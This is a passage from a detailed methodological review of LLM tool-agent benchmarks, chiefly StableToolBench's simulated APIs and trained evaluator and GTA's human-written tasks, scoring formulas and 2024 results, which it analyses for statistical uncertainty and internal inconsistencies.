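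Scores with MirrorAPI, a trained simulator, were close to those with the real APIs, while scores with GPT-4o, a prompted simulator, were much lower. This is good evidence for MirrorAPI and a reason for caution about prompted simulators. The lower scores also show that accepting bad calls does not necessarily make a benchmark easier, since a simulator's replies may lack information that a task needs. The 2024 server used GPT-4 Turbo and had a cache, so its error could be larger or smaller than GPT-4o's.

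The general version of MirrorAPI did poorly on StableToolBench's own APIs. On 200 replies from the cache, it was rated 4.76 and had a BLEU score of 27.1. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a second version, MirrorAPI-Cache, on about 110,500 other replies from the cache, which raised the scores to 8.82 and 84.9. They describe this training data as real API calls, but the 2024 server had also stored simulated replies. Unless the team removed those, MirrorAPI-Cache partly learned to imitate replies that GPT-4 Turbo had made up.

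### Replacing the commercial models

By 2025, Guo and colleagues classed the judges of both earlier benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, as legacy models. Providers usually withdraw such models eventually, and nobody can repeat the original grading after that. Withdrawing GPT-4 Turbo would affect both the grading in StableToolBench and its 2024 server, which uses the model to write replies.

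Switching to a newer judge can move scores by more than ten points and reorder the agents, as the May 2024 regrading showed. Later studies have still had to choose their own judges. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* used GPT-4o, and *ToolOmni* used GPT-5 Mini. Their scores have the same name but come from different judges, so a fair comparison requires grading the old episodes again.

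MirrorAPI partly solves this problem. Guo and colleagues published the weights of both simulators, so anyone can keep a copy and run it on their own hardware. Randomness is turned off by default. They also published a trained evaluator to replace the commercial judge. It measures final answer completeness (FAC), the share of requests that the agent's final answer fully resolves.

Three OpenAI models labelled 3,714 answers from ToolBench's training data as solved or unsolved. The evaluator is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, trained to reproduce such labels. It uses GPT-4 Turbo's style of judgement when grading. As a check, two people labelled 77 answers, and the evaluator's labels were correct for 68 of them (88.3%). That is promising, but with so few answers the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 80% and 94%.

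The evaluator receives only the user's request and the final answer. Guo and colleagues argue that users need the answer and that how the agent reached it matters less. But an agent could ignore its tools and invent an answer that looks complete, and the evaluator would have no tool replies to compare it with. FAC scores were also consistently higher than SoPR scores for the same system. GPT-4o with DFSDT scored 45.3% on FAC and 30.9% on SoPR, and ToolLLaMA with DFSDT scored 37.5% and 22.9%.

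With GPT-4o as the judge and MirrorAPI-Cache supplying the API replies, the SoPR scores are far below those of 2024, when the much older GPT-3.5 reached 63.0% with DFSDT. The advantage of DFSDT also disappeared. It changed the average by half a point or less for ToolLLaMA and GPT-4o mini, and lowered GPT-4o's from 32.0% to 30.9%. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents had less reason to retry because fewer APIs failed. That can only be part of the explanation, because the 2024 server also replaced failed APIs and DFSDT still added 16.4 points for GPT-3.5. The judge, the simulator and most of the agents had changed, and the results do not separate their effects.

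Both versions of StableToolBench also largely stop testing how an agent copes when services go offline, which ToolBench's live APIs tested unintentionally. MirrorAPI can reject a call with bad parameters, but it does not simulate connection failures. Guo and colleagues suggest adding such failures through the simulator's instructions or by hand, though they did not test this.

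## GTA's human-written tasks and running tools, July 2024

StableToolBench kept ToolBench's generated requests and replaced the services behind them. For GTA, Wang and colleagues had people write the requests and chose so few tools that a research group can run nearly all of them on its own server. According to their documentation, they released the dataset on 1 July 2024, the code on 3 July and the paper on 11 July.

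GTA has 229 tasks, each with one or two images. The 252 images include photographs, menus, tables, screenshots and handwritten equations. There are three kinds of task, which differ in what the agent has to produce.

| Kind of task | Number | Example | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 156 | How many boxes of eggs does a recipe need? | One number or phrase |
| Subjective | 16 | What does this sign warn against, and why? | Three answers by different people |
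| Image generation | 57 | Circle the highest-rated restaurant on this map | None |

For image generation, GTA doesn't grade the picture. It checks the arguments that the agent passed to the image tools.

The tasks take two to eight steps, and most take two to four. Of the 229 tasks, 17 use one tool, 147 use two different tools, 50 use three and 15 use four. The reference tool chains contain 557 calls, or about 2.4 per task.

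| Group | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | OCR | Reads the text in an image |
| | ImageDescription | Describes an image |
| | RegionAttributeDescription | Describes one attribute of part of an image |
| | DetectGivenObject | Finds a named object and returns its position |
| Operation | DrawBox | Draws a box on an image |
| | AddText | Writes text on an image |
| | GoogleSearch | Returns search results |
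| Logic | Calculator | Evaluates an arithmetic expression |
| | Solver | Solves equations with Python code |
| | Plot | Draws a chart with Python code |
| | MathOCR | Converts a pictured formula to LaTeX, a text notation |
| | CountGivenObject | Counts a named object in an image |
| Creativity | TextToImage | Generates an image from a description |
| | ImageStylization | Changes the style of an image |

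GTA's grouping of tools is somewhat arbitrary. MathOCR and CountGivenObject both read images, but Wang and colleagues class them as logic tools. The grouping affects the results because GTA reports a separate tool-selection score for each group.

Most of the 16 models in the original tests accept only text. These models can pass an image file to a tool, but they get information about what the image shows only from the tool's reply.

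### Requests that leave out the steps

Wang and colleagues argue that requests written by AI often reveal how to solve them. Their example from ToolBench begins with "Need to create an ASCII art representation of a mathematical equation", followed by a request to turn a piece of text into ASCII art as well. The APIs for this task are figlet, list figlet styles and matheq. The request names each product the user wants, and each corresponds closely to an API.

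One GTA request asks the agent to turn a table into a chart of the same type as an example chart. The agent needs OCR to read the table, ImageDescription to identify the example's chart type, and Plot to draw the new chart. The user doesn't mention reading text or describing a picture, so the agent has to work out that it needs to do both.

The ToolBench request seems to be one of the human-written examples that Qin and colleagues gave ChatGPT. The criticism still largely holds, because ChatGPT imitated those examples when it wrote the test tasks.

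GTA's own requests also vary in how much they reveal about the tools needed. The word "chart" points fairly directly to Plot, and the full version of the request specifies what goes on each axis. Another request, to convert a photo to cartoon style and add a title in font size 16, matches ImageStylization and one of AddText's arguments almost word for word. Questions with numerical answers reveal less, because the user states only what they want to know.

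### The egg-box task

In one objective task, the user supplies a photo of eggs and a recipe, and asks how many boxes of eggs they need for twelve servings of the dish. The number of eggs in a box and the number the recipe uses appear only in the images.

The agent can use ImageDescription to find out which file shows what. It then calls CountGivenObject on the photo, with "egg" as the object, to get the number of eggs in a box, *b*. OCR returns the text of the recipe, from which the model must pick out the number of eggs per serving, *e*. Twelve servings need 12*e* eggs, and since shops sell whole boxes, the model has to round up:

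boxes = ⌈12*e* / *b*⌉ = 2.

Suppose a box holds ten eggs and each serving needs one. The user needs 12 eggs, or 1.2 boxes, and must buy two. A model that stops at 1.2 has used every tool correctly and still given a useless answer. The agent would also be wrong if CountGivenObject returned 12 instead of ten, because it would answer one box. If the tool returned nine, the agent would still answer two, and nobody looking only at the answer would notice the mistake.

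This task appears twice in the paper, and only one version lists Calculator among the tools. Whether the task needs a calculator is debatable, since most language models can divide 12 by ten without help. The "correct" set of tools is therefore partly a matter of judgement, even with human-recorded solutions.

### How people wrote and solved the tasks

Experts first wrote 15 example tasks with different tool combinations. Annotators then wrote variations on each one. They could use images from the web, if they recorded the URL, or make their own photos and drawings. Each request had to require at least two steps and could not obviously refer to a tool, which ruled out wordings such as "Please detect the orange".

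In one of the 15 examples, the agent is shown a fruit and asked how many grams of it would meet the recommended daily vitamin C intake for a 23-year-old woman. The agent has to recognise the fruit as an orange, look up its vitamin C content (53 mg per 100 g) and the recommended intake (75 mg), and calculate 75 ÷ 53 × 100 ≈ 142 grams.

For each example, the instructions asked for ten variations, written in three ways:

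- Six variations kept the same tools in a new situation. One asks how much milk a pictured animal can produce in 725 days.
- Two replaced one tool. With CountGivenObject in place of GoogleSearch, the question became what the fruit in a picture costs at given prices.
- Two added or removed tools. With CountGivenObject added, the user asks how much sugar several bottles of cola contain.

This method let Wang and colleagues control which tools the benchmark covers. It also made many of the tasks very similar. A model that handles one receipt well will probably handle others, so the 229 tasks provide less independent evidence than 229 unrelated tasks would.

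Three annotators with computer science training then solved each task by calling the tools themselves. They recorded every call and result, along with the final answer. A reference tool chain of *m* steps is written as

*C* = {*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ}, with *s*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ),

where *t*ᵢ is the tool in step *i*, *a*ᵢ its arguments and *r*ᵢ the value it returned. The finished file for a task holds its tools, its images and a dialogue between user, assistant and tool that contains this chain.

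GPT-4, one of the models that GTA later tested, drafted a chain of tool calls for every request to show annotators the format. The annotators had to run the tools and record the real results, which should have removed any invented values. The drafts could still have influenced which sequence of calls they chose when two were equally good.

### What the discarded tasks would have tested

The annotators discarded a task if a tool could not read an image correctly. Wang and colleagues explain that GTA is meant to evaluate the language model, not the tools. They do not report how many tasks the annotators discarded for this reason.

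The rule makes failures easier to interpret. When an agent gives a wrong price for a receipt, the tester knows that OCR can read that receipt. But the rule also removes the cases in which a good agent would doubt its tools and check with another one, such as when OCR reads the price of a coffee as 350 dollars or the count of eggs contradicts the image description. The tools of 2023 and 2024 could handle the remaining images, so these are probably clearer than the pictures people usually send.

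The tools can still fail during a test, because the annotators checked them only with their own arguments, and an agent might ask for a different object name or part of the image. In the original runs, 25% of GPT-4's failed calls fell into a residual category made up mainly of internal tool errors. An agent can therefore get an error message, but few GTA tasks include a tool that returns a plausible wrong answer to a sensible call.

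In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark from Apple, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in 53% of failures, the agent extracted the wrong information from an image but otherwise followed the right steps. The models in that benchmark see the images themselves, so the figure does not apply directly to GTA's tools, but it suggests that GTA's filter removed one of the more important ways for a capable agent to fail.

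### Search questions with a fixed date or source

Answers to questions about the web can change over time, so Wang and colleagues told annotators to specify a date, website or organisation. For example, annotators could ask for a university's 2023 position in the QS ranking, but not simply for its ranking. They also had to save a screenshot and the address of the page with the answer. They could not write questions that a model could answer from memory.

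A question that specifies a date has a fixed answer, but a later search may not find it. One example asks how many Boeing 787-8 aircraft an airline owned on 31 December 2023. The saved evidence is the Wikipedia article on All Nippon Airways, which editors can update when the fleet changes. The correct answer remains 36, but an agent searching in 2026 may find a newer number.

Naming a source without a date does less to keep an answer from changing. One acceptable question in the instructions is how long Donald Trump's term in office is "according to Wikipedia". He has since begun a second term, so an answer that counts his total time in office would have changed. Recipes and farming websites can change too.

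The rule against questions that a model can answer from memory also becomes less effective over time. The 2023 rankings were recent when annotators wrote the tasks, but a model trained in 2026 may well know them. It could then answer correctly without searching, and its higher score would partly reflect newer training data. At least one sample question given to the annotators may have had this problem from the start. It asks how many cores a pictured processor has, which many models would know after reading the processor's name.

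### Keys and old software

Wang and colleagues call GTA self-contained in their datasheet, a standard description of a dataset. This is true of the files, and a tester can check single steps against the reference chains without running any tools. Testing a whole episode does require running them. Most run on the tester's own server, but GoogleSearch needs a key from Serper, a company that sells access to Google results, and MathOCR needs one from Mathpix, which sells formula recognition.

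In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted many of GTA's numerical tasks by type and labelled 35 as web facts and 17 as mathematical equations. If the web-fact tasks need Serper and the equation tasks need Mathpix, they make up about 20% and 10% of the 172 tasks with text answers. An agent that had neither key and failed all of them could score at most about 70% on those 172 tasks. Some image-generation tasks may also need these services, since one example asks for a graph of a handwritten formula.

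Even a full run should need few paid calls, because the reference chains contain only 557 calls in total, and most of those probably go to tools on the tester's own server. The greater risk is that one of the companies changes or withdraws its service, as many API owners on RapidAPI did, though replacing two services is much easier than replacing thousands.

GTA's search tool comes from AgentLego, the open-source library that runs the benchmark's tools. By default, according to AgentLego's *GoogleSearch*, it waits up to five seconds for Serper, requests ten results, limits the length of the output and leaves out web addresses. None of GTA's 14 tools opens a web page, so if Google no longer shows the relevant sentence in its results, the agent can only try another query. When a question requires a particular website, the agent may not be able to tell which result came from it without the web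 addresses.

The software is also dated. The current installation instructions cover GTA-2, an April 2026 extension that keeps the original tasks under the name GTA-Atomic. They require version 4.40.1 of the model library transformers for the evaluation software and version 2.1.0 of the image library mmcv for the tools. Wang and colleagues also tell users to change a setting by hand on line 1279 of an installed transformers file, which works only if that line contains the setting in the user's version.

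Groups can still test new models under these requirements, because the model runs separately and the harness contacts it over the network. The requirements mainly affect the tools. If a group updates the libraries or installs a different image-description model, the agent may receive different text for the same picture.

### Studies that replaced the tools

Some researchers have run GTA's tasks with other tools. T3-Agent, the system in *Multi-modal Agent Tuning* (2024), has a web search tool that is itself an agent. The tool searches Google, opens pages and answers questions about their text. GTA's original tool only returns search results, so T3-Agent's tool does some of the work that GTA was designed to test in the main model.

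*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) used GTA to evaluate a training method. If a tool call exactly matched one in the task's reference chain, the agent received the recorded reply. GPT-4o answered other OCR and search calls, and the remaining calls went to the live tools. The paper describes this as GTA's own procedure, but in the procedure Wang and colleagues published, the model calls the real tools throughout.

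The recorded replies make tests more repeatable and preserve the 2024 search results. They may also make the tasks easier, because an agent that makes the expected call always gets the reply that led the annotators to the answer. The GPT-4o stage may read a blurred menu better than the original OCR tool, but it could also invent a search result. Scores from either study therefore shouldn't be compared directly with the original ones, even though the questions are the same.

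Changes to the dataset could cause similar problems. Wang and colleagues promise to remove an image if its author asks, and they plan to keep old versions of the dataset only in special cases, for at most a year. A group that wants to repeat its test later should keep a copy of everything it used.

### Few tools and no lasting state

The paper names two limitations. All the requests are in English, and human-written tasks and tool chains cost more per task than generated ones. The higher cost helps explain why GTA is so much smaller than ToolBench.

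Ma and colleagues criticise GTA for having only 14 tools and no lasting state. In a benchmark with state, a tool call can change something that later calls depend on, such as the contents of a shopping basket. GTA's tools only return text or a new image, so it cannot measure how carefully an agent avoids mistakes such as booking the wrong flight or deleting the wrong message. The user also supplies all the images at the start and never changes their mind.

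*MM-ToolSandBox* has 511 tools and covers all of these situations by simulating the applications and using language models to play the user and evaluate the agent's behavior. GTA is simpler to run, since a tester can repeat a task without restoring a database, and most answers are a number or phrase that a program can check.

GTA has so few tools that the whole list also fits in an agent's prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured the descriptions of all 14 tools at 2,147 tokens. GTA therefore needs no retriever like ToolBench's, and a poor choice of tool comes from the model, not from a retriever. Choosing among 14 tools is still hard for small models. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a shorter list chosen for each type of task, six of seven models improved, and the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 10.7% to 22.3%.

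## How GTA scores single steps and whole episodes

GTA tests a model in two modes. In step-by-step mode, the model predicts the next step in a solution that a person has recorded, and no tools run. In end-to-end mode, the model uses working tools to complete the task by itself. Wang and colleagues treat AnsAcc, the accuracy of the final answer in end-to-end mode, as the measure of overall performance. The other scores help show where a model goes wrong.

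### Predicting the next recorded step

In the egg-box task from the previous section, the annotator might have called ImageDescription, then CountGivenObject, then OCR. The model first sees only the request and has to write the first call. Whatever it writes, the harness then shows it the annotator's ImageDescription call with the recorded result, and the model has to write the second call. After seeing the annotator's third call and its result, the model has to write the final answer. Unlike in a real episode, a mistake never carries over to the next step.

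This mode produces four scores.

| Score | What it measures | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|
| InstAcc | Share of steps without an execution error, as a test of following instructions | 729 steps |
| ToolAcc | Share of calls for which the model picks the annotator's tool | 557 calls |
| ArgAcc | Share of calls for which the model gives the right arguments | 557 calls |
| SummAcc | Accuracy of the final answer when the model has all the correct results | 172 answers |

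The published percentages fit these totals, which the paper does not print. Every ToolAcc and ArgAcc score corresponds to a whole number of calls out of 557, the number of calls in all the reference tool chains. Every InstAcc score corresponds to a whole number out of 729, the 557 calls plus the 172 text answers. The total for SummAcc is a guess based on these counts. Other studies may use the same names for different measures. *ReGRPO* (2026), for example, uses ToolAcc for the validity of tool calls.

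ArgAcc is the hardest of the four metrics to interpret. Wang and colleagues define it as the accuracy of predicting argument names, but later write that the problem with arguments involves both values and format. Predicting names alone should be easy, since most GTA tools take little more than an image and some text. But GPT-4 got the arguments right in only 211 of 557 calls, so the scoring probably compares values as well.

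If the scoring compares argument values, the method of comparison matters. The annotators' instructions include a search for "Vitamin C content in oranges per 100g". A model that searches for "orange vitamin C mg per 100 g" would get much the same results, but an exact comparison would mark its argument wrong. It would also mark a sum wrong if the terms were in a different order.

The fixed order of steps causes a similar problem for ToolAcc. Suppose a model predicts OCR at step one, to read the recipe first. This is marked wrong, and the harness gives the model the ImageDescription result. The model predicts OCR again at step two, which is also wrong, and at step three, which is correct. Its ToolAcc for this task is one in three, although in a real episode it might have made all three calls in its own order and answered correctly.

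A benchmark can avoid this by storing more than one solution. The benchmark in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) accepts several sets of tool calls when a task can be safely divided in different ways. This makes the scoring fairer to unusual agents, but someone has to think of the alternatives in advance.

### Running the whole task

In end-to-end mode, GTA scores the answer and the choice of tools separately. The order of calls no longer matters, because the tool score only compares the set of tools the agent used with the set in the reference chain.

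The tool score is an F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision *P* is the share of the agent's tools that belong to the reference set. Recall *R* is the share of the reference set that the agent used. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

GTA reports F1 separately for perception, operation, logic and creativity tools. If the reference set has OCR as its only perception tool, and the agent uses both OCR and ImageDescription, then *P* = 1/2, *R* = 1 and F1 = 2/3. The extra call lowers the score even if it prevented a mistake. Similarly, an agent that adds up the food prices on a receipt without calling Calculator loses credit for omitting a logic tool, even if its total is right.

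F1 also doesn't take the arguments into account. GPT-3.5 had the highest creativity F1 of all the models, 97.3%, compared with 89.55% for GPT-4. It was evidently good at selecting when to generate or restyle an image, but the image scores below show that it was much worse at specifying what the image should contain.

### Three formulas for an answer

AnsAcc covers only the 172 objective and subjective tasks. A second version, AnsAcc w/ ImgGen, adds the 57 image-generation tasks. Each kind of task has its own formula, and none uses an LLM judge.

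**Objective tasks.** Each task has a list of required phrases and a list of forbidden ones. The score is

*s* = 1 if the answer contains every required phrase and no forbidden phrase, and *s* = 0 otherwise.

One example task asks for *x* in a handwritten equation whose solutions are −1 and −5. If both numbers are on the required list, "*x* is −1 or −5" scores 1 and "*x* is −1" scores 0. Forbidden phrases help penalize hedging. If −3 is on the forbidden list, an answer that offers −1, −3 and −5 as possibilities also scores 0.

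This method takes little compute and always gives the same answer the same score, but it doesn't account for what an answer means. In another example task, a user with 22 dollars wants lunch for two. The user doesn't eat doughnuts, and their mother doesn't eat chicken. The correct answer gives the user a chicken burger and a pancake, and the mother a beef burger and jelly doughnuts. An answer that swaps the two meals breaks both conditions but names the same four foods, so it would pass a check against a list of food names.

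Short numeric answers can also produce false matches. The answer to the egg-box task is 2, but a simple text search would find a 2 in "12 eggs" or "1.2 boxes". Searching for whole words excludes the 12 but may not exclude 1.2, because common search tools treat a decimal point as the end of a word. An annotator can put "1.2" on the forbidden list, but only if they anticipate that mistake.

Matching can also reject correct answers. In one example, the question is what percentage of people in a photo wear helmets, and the reference answer is 62.5%. "Five out of eight" is equally correct but would fail unless the annotator had allowed for it.

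The reference can also be doubtful. In one example, a microwave has a one-minute button and a ten-second button, and the reference method for heating food for two minutes is to press the first once, the second three times, and then start, which adds up to 90 seconds. The start button on this microwave may add another 30 seconds. If it doesn't, the reference is wrong, and an agent that recommends pressing the one-minute button twice is right.

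**Subjective tasks.** A small language model called All-MPNet-Base-V2 turns the agent's answer and each of the three reference answers into vectors, written *E*pred and *E*ref here. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values raised to zero:

*s* = max( (*E*pred · *E*ref) / (‖*E*pred‖ ‖*E*ref‖), 0 ).

When GTA compares an answer with three references, it uses the highest similarity as the score. For example, if an agent explains what a warning sign means and its answer has similarities of 0.62, 0.81 and 0.74 to the references, it scores 0.81 for the task.

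GTA sets no threshold below which an answer to a subjective task counts as wrong. The reference answer for the sign is that the user should avoid swimming because of a dangerous current. An answer that warns against fishing because of a dangerous current shares most of those words and would probably get much of the credit. A correct answer rarely gets full marks, because it would have to match a reference almost exactly. An agent that answered everything correctly but averaged 0.8 on the subjective tasks would have an AnsAcc of about 98%.

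The 16 subjective tasks can contribute at most 9.3 points to AnsAcc, so partial credit on them could make up much of a 10% score but only a small part of an 80% score.

**Image-generation tasks.** For each image tool in the reference chain, GTA checks whether the agent used that tool and how similar the arguments were, and then multiplies the results:

*s* = ∏ᵢ *I*(*t*ᵢ ∈ *T*pred) · SimScore(*arg*ᵢ, *arg*pred).

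The indicator *I* is 1 if the agent used tool *t*ᵢ and 0 if it did not. Suppose a task requires the agent to turn a photo into a cartoon and add a title. If the agent's arguments have a similarity to the reference of 0.9 for ImageStylization and 0.8 for AddText, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the agent never calls AddText, the second factor is 0, so the score is 0 however good the cartoon is. Multiplying also makes long tasks harder. If every step has a similarity of 0.9, a task with one tool scores 0.9 and a task with three scores 0.73.

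Wang and colleagues reason that the arguments determine the image, so correct arguments should give a correct image. This reasoning works well for DrawBox and less well for TextToImage, where many descriptions would satisfy a request for a picture of a cake with certain ingredients.

The GTA paper does not define SimScore. If it compares text, as the formula for subjective queries does, it is a poor way to compare positions. For example, the annotators' instructions contain a box with the coordinates (49, 1, 342, 240). The box (449, 1, 742, 240) differs by only two characters, but the two boxes don't overlap.

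The formula covers AddText, DrawBox, TextToImage and ImageStylization but leaves out Plot, although some tasks ask for a chart. If Plot is a task's only image tool, the product would have no factors and would equal 1 by convention, so every agent would get full marks for the chart. The published results rule this out, because several models appear to have scored zero on image tasks. The code must therefore handle charts in a way the formula does not describe.

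### The 2024 results

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models. The table shows ten of them, and all figures are percentages. GPT-4 is the November 2023 version.

| Model | AnsAcc | AnsAcc w/ ImgGen | InstAcc | ToolAcc | ArgAcc | SummAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.59 | 44.90 | 85.19 | 61.40 | 37.88 | 75.00 |
| GPT-4o | 41.52 | 40.05 | 86.42 | 70.38 | 35.19 | 72.77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.62 | 21.18 | 67.63 | 42.91 | 20.83 | 60.24 |
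| Claude 3 Opus | 23.44 | 14.47 | 64.75 | 54.40 | 17.59 | 73.81 |
| Mistral Large | 17.06 | 11.94 | 58.98 | 38.42 | 11.13 | 68.03 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 13.32 | 10.22 | 48.83 | 24.96 | 7.90 | 68.70 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 12.42 | 9.33 | 42.25 | 18.85 | 6.28 | 60.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 10.56 | 7.93 | 29.77 | 7.36 | 0.18 | 49.38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.32 | 6.25 | 47.60 | 36.80 | 4.31 | 69.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.10 | 2.74 | 45.95 | 11.31 | 0.00 | 36.88 |

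The two best models solved fewer than half the tasks, and all the others scored below 25%. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same series, but size was a poor predictor of score across different series. Qwen1.5-7B, for instance, scored higher than Llama 3 70B.

These scores come from a small set of tasks. Treating each task as simply right or wrong, the standard error of GPT-4's AnsAcc is

√(0.4659 × 0.5341 / 172) ≈ 0.038,

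or 3.8 points. On a similar but different set of 172 tasks, GPT-4 could plausibly have scored anywhere from 39% to 54%. Its lead over GPT-4o is 5.1 points, or about nine tasks, and the standard error of that difference is about 5.3 points if the two results are independent. Both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task might be more precise, but the paper reports only totals. On these figures, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not clearly different, while both are clearly better than GPT-3.5.

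The true uncertainty is probably larger, because so many of the tasks are variations on one another.

SummAcc helps in interpreting the end-to-end scores, because GPT-4 reached only 75% on it even with every correct tool result already supplied. If SummAcc uses the same scoring rules as AnsAcc, which seems likely, GPT-4 lost about a quarter of the available marks for reasons unrelated to calling tools. It may have reasoned badly from the results or phrased good answers in a way that the matching rules rejected, and the published scores do not separate these two causes.

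### Were arguments the bottleneck?

Wang and colleagues conclude that predicting arguments was the models' main weakness. They compare the four step-by-step skills to the staves of a bucket, whose shortest stave limits how much water it holds. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Qwen1.5-14B on InstAcc, ToolAcc and SummAcc, but had lower ArgAcc and AnsAcc. GPT-4o likewise picked the right tool more often than GPT-4, but did worse on arguments and final answers.

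"GTA: A Benchmark for General Tool Agents" found that, of the four scores, ArgAcc correlated most strongly with AnsAcc. Recalculating from the published results for all 16 models gives correlations of 0.98 for ArgAcc, 0.90 for ToolAcc, 0.87 for InstAcc and 0.66 for SummAcc. These values are high largely because the five commercial models were better at nearly everything. Among the 11 open models, the correlation for ArgAcc falls to 0.67 but is still the highest of the four.

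The bucket comparison fails for the weakest models. Qwen1.5-7B got the arguments right in only one of 557 calls, yet its AnsAcc of 10.56% equals about 18 full marks. The subjective tasks can account for at most 16 of those, so at least three objective answers passed, and probably many more did. Its perception F1 was also zero, so it never used OCR, ImageDescription or another perception tool where the reference chain did. It could still have got some information about the images from CountGivenObject, which GTA classes as a logic tool.

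This could be because the model behaved differently in the two modes, made calls that worked without matching the reference, or guessed. Partial credit for vague subjective answers would also raise the score. A model can evidently reach an AnsAcc of around 10% with very little of the tool use that GTA was built to test. A run without tools would show how much of a score comes from guesses and partial credit, but the paper does not include one.

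### What went wrong in the failed calls

Wang and colleagues sorted each model's failed calls into those that broke the required format, those with badly formatted arguments, and the rest, which were mostly internal tool errors. Most models had one main type of failure. Format errors made up 70.29% of GPT-4's failures, and badly formatted arguments made up 82.86% of Claude 3 Opus's. The printed shares are not wholly reliable, because they do not add up to 100% for four of the five commercial models. GPT-4o's add up to 111% and Mistral Large's to 80%.

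A closer look at two models gives a clearer picture.

| Error | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user for more information | 24 | 0 |
| Wrote a thought and took no action | 31 | 2 |
| Wrote arguments in invalid JSON, the required data format | 5 | 118 |
| Tried to call several tools at once | 1 | 43 |
| Added extra text that spoiled the arguments | 0 | 51 |
| Repeated parts of the prompt | 0 | 41 |
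| Gave a final answer in the wrong format | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 62 | 260 |

Llama 3 8B struggled to write a valid call, whereas in 55 of its 62 errors GPT-4 made no call and gave no final answer. Only five of GPT-4's errors involved invalid arguments. The general conclusion about arguments therefore fits Llama 3 8B much better than GPT-4, the best model, at least for errors of this kind. The count leaves out calls that ran normally with a bad value, such as a search for the wrong product.

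Many of GPT-4's failures also depend on the harness. A harness that told it to continue when it produced only a thought might have prevented some of those 31 failures. Llama 3 8B's 43 attempts to call several tools at once were errors because this agent system does not support parallel calls, though some may have been sensible plans.

Model series also differed in how readily they called tools. Yi and DeepSeek models called tools often but frequently got the format wrong. Qwen models made fewer calls, but a larger share of them succeeded. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yi and DeepSeek models need better instruction-following and that Qwen models need to be less cautious.

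They tested whether training on the format would help by comparing Llama-2-Chat-7B with Agent-Flan-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on ReAct and JSON examples.

| Score | Llama-2-Chat-7B | Agent-Flan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| InstAcc | 30.86 | 71.60 |
| ToolAcc | 16.34 | 41.11 |
| ArgAcc | 0.36 | 6.82 |
| SummAcc | 47.69 | 52.88 |
| AnsAcc | 3.96 | 6.45 |

The training more than doubled InstAcc and ToolAcc but raised AnsAcc by only 2.5 points, or about four tasks. This model needed to learn to write readable calls, but that was far from enough for it to reach correct answers.

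### Two impossible image scores

The two answer scores in the main results allow a simple check. If AnsAcc w/ ImgGen is the average over all 229 tasks, then

AnsAcc w/ ImgGen = (172 × AnsAcc + 57 × *G*) / 229,

where *G* is the average score on the image tasks. *G* cannot be negative, so the combined score can't be lower than 172/229, or 75.1%, of AnsAcc.

The formula fits most of the published results. For seven of the 16 models, including Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 3 70B, the combined score equals this minimum to within rounding, which implies that they scored zero on the image tasks. *G* is about 40% for GPT-4, 36% for GPT-4o and 14% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's *G* is low despite its excellent creativity F1 because it usually chose the right tool but lost most of the marks on other things, presumably the arguments.

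Two models break the rule.

| Model | AnsAcc | Lowest possible combined score | Published combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.44 | 17.61 | 14.47 |
| Mistral Large | 17.06 | 12.81 | 11.94 |

Claude 3 Opus would have needed to average about −13% on the image tasks to produce these numbers. The paper does not explain this. The two columns may come from different runs, or someone may have copied a number wrongly. The two affected models are also among the four whose error shares do not add up to 100%, which makes a mix of runs somewhat more plausible than a single copying error. Either way, the two models' combined scores are unreliable, and their AnsAcc may need checking too.

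### Scores since 2025

The models in the original results are now several generations old. Wang and colleagues added DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models to the leaderboard in March 2025. On 14 February 2026 they added GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Qwen3-235B-A22B series.

In April 2026, *GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that frontier models scored below 50% on the original tasks, now called GTA-Atomic. The models added to the leaderboard that February all date from 2025, so this result is little evidence of what the best models could do by the end of 2026. It is still surprising, because a 2023 version of GPT-4 had already reached 46.59% and models improved greatly over the next two years.

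Wang, Liu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models struggle with even short tasks. That may be part of the reason, but the grading method and the tools could also be lowering the scores. A better model would still have to use the same image-description tool, match the same phrases, and find web facts from 2023 in current search results.

Results from other set-ups support the second explanation. Wizwand, a website that collects published scores, has a page called *Multimodal tool-use on GTA* that lists answer accuracies of 60.9% for GPT-5, 58.4% for GPT-4.1 and 57.1% for GPT-4o, all dated March 2026. GPT-4o scores 15.6 points above its original AnsAcc there. A newer version of GPT-4o may account for some of the gain, but these results also include a score for executing code, which the original GTA does not have, so the agents evidently worked differently. GPT-5 leads GPT-4o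 by only 3.8 points, about one standard error. The change of set-up appears to have made more difference than the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Small open models still score much lower in the official harness. In their September 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues ran each of their seven models once, with extended reasoning turned off, on 112 GTA-Atomic requests from three types of task. Qwen3-8B answered 12 correctly with the full list of tools and only 25 with the shorter list.

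## Later studies that kept the tasks and changed the scoring, late 2024 to 2026

Several teams have since used GTA or ToolBench to test new ways of training agents. They kept the users' requests but changed the tools, the list of tasks or how they counted successes. They often kept the old names for the scores, so one column of a results table can contain numbers that measure different things.

### T3-Agent and the 156 objective tasks

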